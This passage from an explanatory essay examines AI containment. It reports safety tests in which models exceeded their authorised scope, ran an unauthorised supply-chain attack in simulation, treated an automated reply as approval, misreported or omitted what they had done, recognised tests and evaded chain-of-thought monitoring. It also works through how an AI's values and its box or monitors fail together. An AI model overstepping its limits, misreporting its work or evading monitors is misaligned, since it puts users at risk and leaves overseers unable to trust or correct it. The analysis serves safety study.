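Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, seemed to be a great improvement. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company wrote a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it exceeds its scope. Fast Company Middle East reports that Astra never did so. But AISI tested Astra for a different failure and got the opposite ranking:

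| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: went beyond the authorised target | not reported | 48.2% | 0% |
| AISI: completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack in a simulation | 0% | 6.3% | 29.2% |

A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software that the target relies on. AISI ran its test entirely in simulation. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that Astra had received a summary of earlier failed attempts before it proposed the attack. AISI's test and OpenAI's both examine what a model does when the permitted approach isn't working.

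The results may be opposite because OpenAI designed its test around an incident it already knew about. Training against that kind of failure could make a model avoid it without making the model respect limits in general, as the nearest unblocked strategy problem would predict. Ability may also matter, since AISI's percentages count completed attacks and a weaker model may try and fail. A score of 0% also doesn't mean that a model never exceeds its scope. A model that did so in 1% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 300 runs without a failure.

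Some details of AISI's test suggest that Astra followed the wording of its limits more closely than their purpose. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when its own reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated. Punto Informatico reports that Astra justified its actions by claiming that the attack wasn't dangerous or wasn't forbidden. Vague wording can't explain every case, because Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack on simulated internet targets after AISI rewrote the instructions so that only the listed local systems were in scope.

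AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity, so the results concern the model's own restraint, not the product customers use. AISI considers the main limitation of its test to be that Astra may have noticed it was in a simulation and behaved differently. The model might be more careful outside the simulation, but AISI thinks it possible that it would attempt the same thing there.

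The same doubt applies to good results, because a model that recognises a test may behave unusually well. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found that Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, but acknowledged that a model's awareness of being tested limits what such results show. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the company's findings, rejects drawing broad conclusions about a model's alignment from everyday tasks. Few of these tasks give a model much to gain by exceeding its scope.

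OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse on the company's own tests, and in late September OpenAI shelved its planned October release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them, and that in some tests it misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count.

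Jain also described a trade-off involving "model laziness", in which an AI stops before finishing its task. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at avoiding this. A model that pushes through obstacles is more useful, but it may also push through limits that its users want it to respect. The bulldozer AI has the same problem, because anything that makes it try harder to move earth also makes it try harder to get more computers.

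Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI planned to look for the cause, keep the underlying model and use further training to reward the right behaviour. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. According to OpenAI's account of its safety tests, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it more often left known obstacles out of its reports and showed more signs of recognising when it was in a test. Thezvi argues that similar scores imply a decline, because models are getting better at spotting tests while the tasks people give them are getting harder.

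Training has clearly changed how these models behave, with a fall from 48.2% to 0% on one test. But it hasn't yet produced a model that reliably stays within scope when the situation changes.

### Using both kinds together

If neither kind of containment is reliable alone, designers can use both. Suppose an AI's values and its box each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, both occur with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so adding the box prevents nine-tenths of the disasters that failed values would otherwise cause. But if the box fails in 80% of the cases in which the values fail, both failures occur with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and the box prevents only a fifth of those disasters.

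The box could still look very good in ordinary use. Suppose the values fail in 10 of every 100 cases, and the box also fails in 10, 8 of which are cases where the values have failed too. The box then fails in 80% of the cases where the values fail, but in only 2 of the 90 where they hold, or about 2%. Developers who have mostly watched the box hold well-behaved AIs would judge it by the 2% rate, but they need to know the 80% rate.

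Such dependence is likely, most obviously because an AI whose values hold doesn't test its external containment, so even weak containment can hold for years. If those values fail, the AI may search for weaknesses, and the ability that lets it find gaps in its own goals also helps it find gaps in software. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over a well-defended simulated network in every completed run, though with their safeguards off, no human defenders and some help from a configuration mistake.

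Monitoring can also fail when an AI's values do. A monitor that relies on an AI's account of its own actions is least reliable when the AI is deceptive, which is when people most need it. Developers also monitor an AI's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before it answers. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra could evade this monitoring in some tests, mostly ones where testers had told it to try. OpenAI's account of GPT-6.2 Astra, as thezvi quotes it, says the newer model is better at evading the monitoring in some tests.

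The same people may also make the same mistake in both the AI's goals and its box. If the bulldozer engineers don't realise that the simulation service runs programs, they will leave it out of the AI's penalty and also allow it through the network filter. Babcock and colleagues' advice to combine dissimilar barriers therefore applies here too. One team could design the box assuming the AI is hostile, while another designs the AI as if there were no box. If this reduced the box's failure rate against a hostile AI from 80% to 30%, the combined risk would fall from 8% to 3%.

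Developers can estimate that rate by having a capable AI attack the box. A team at AISI does something similar with the monitors AI companies use internally. The estimate goes out of date as models improve. After testing Astra, AISI warned that sandboxes and monitoring could become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee.

OpenAI now uses both kinds of containment. In September 2026, its *Path to Astra* said that the company's safeguards had to deal with unauthorised actions by the model as well as misuse by people, both during development and before release. OpenAI treats alignment as its main protection and adds monitoring, the order Yudkowsky recommends. It has since relied on isolation as well. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company paused training its most capable models and resumed only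 after cutting off their internet access.

Developers can justify trusting such a combination with a safety case, which AISI defines as a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a particular setting. A safety case that covers both the AI's values and its box needs evidence of how well the box holds an AI whose values have failed. Without that evidence, developers can't just multiply the two failure rates. If each safeguard fails 10% of the time, they can conclude only that both fail together at most 10% of the time, which is no better than either safeguard alone.
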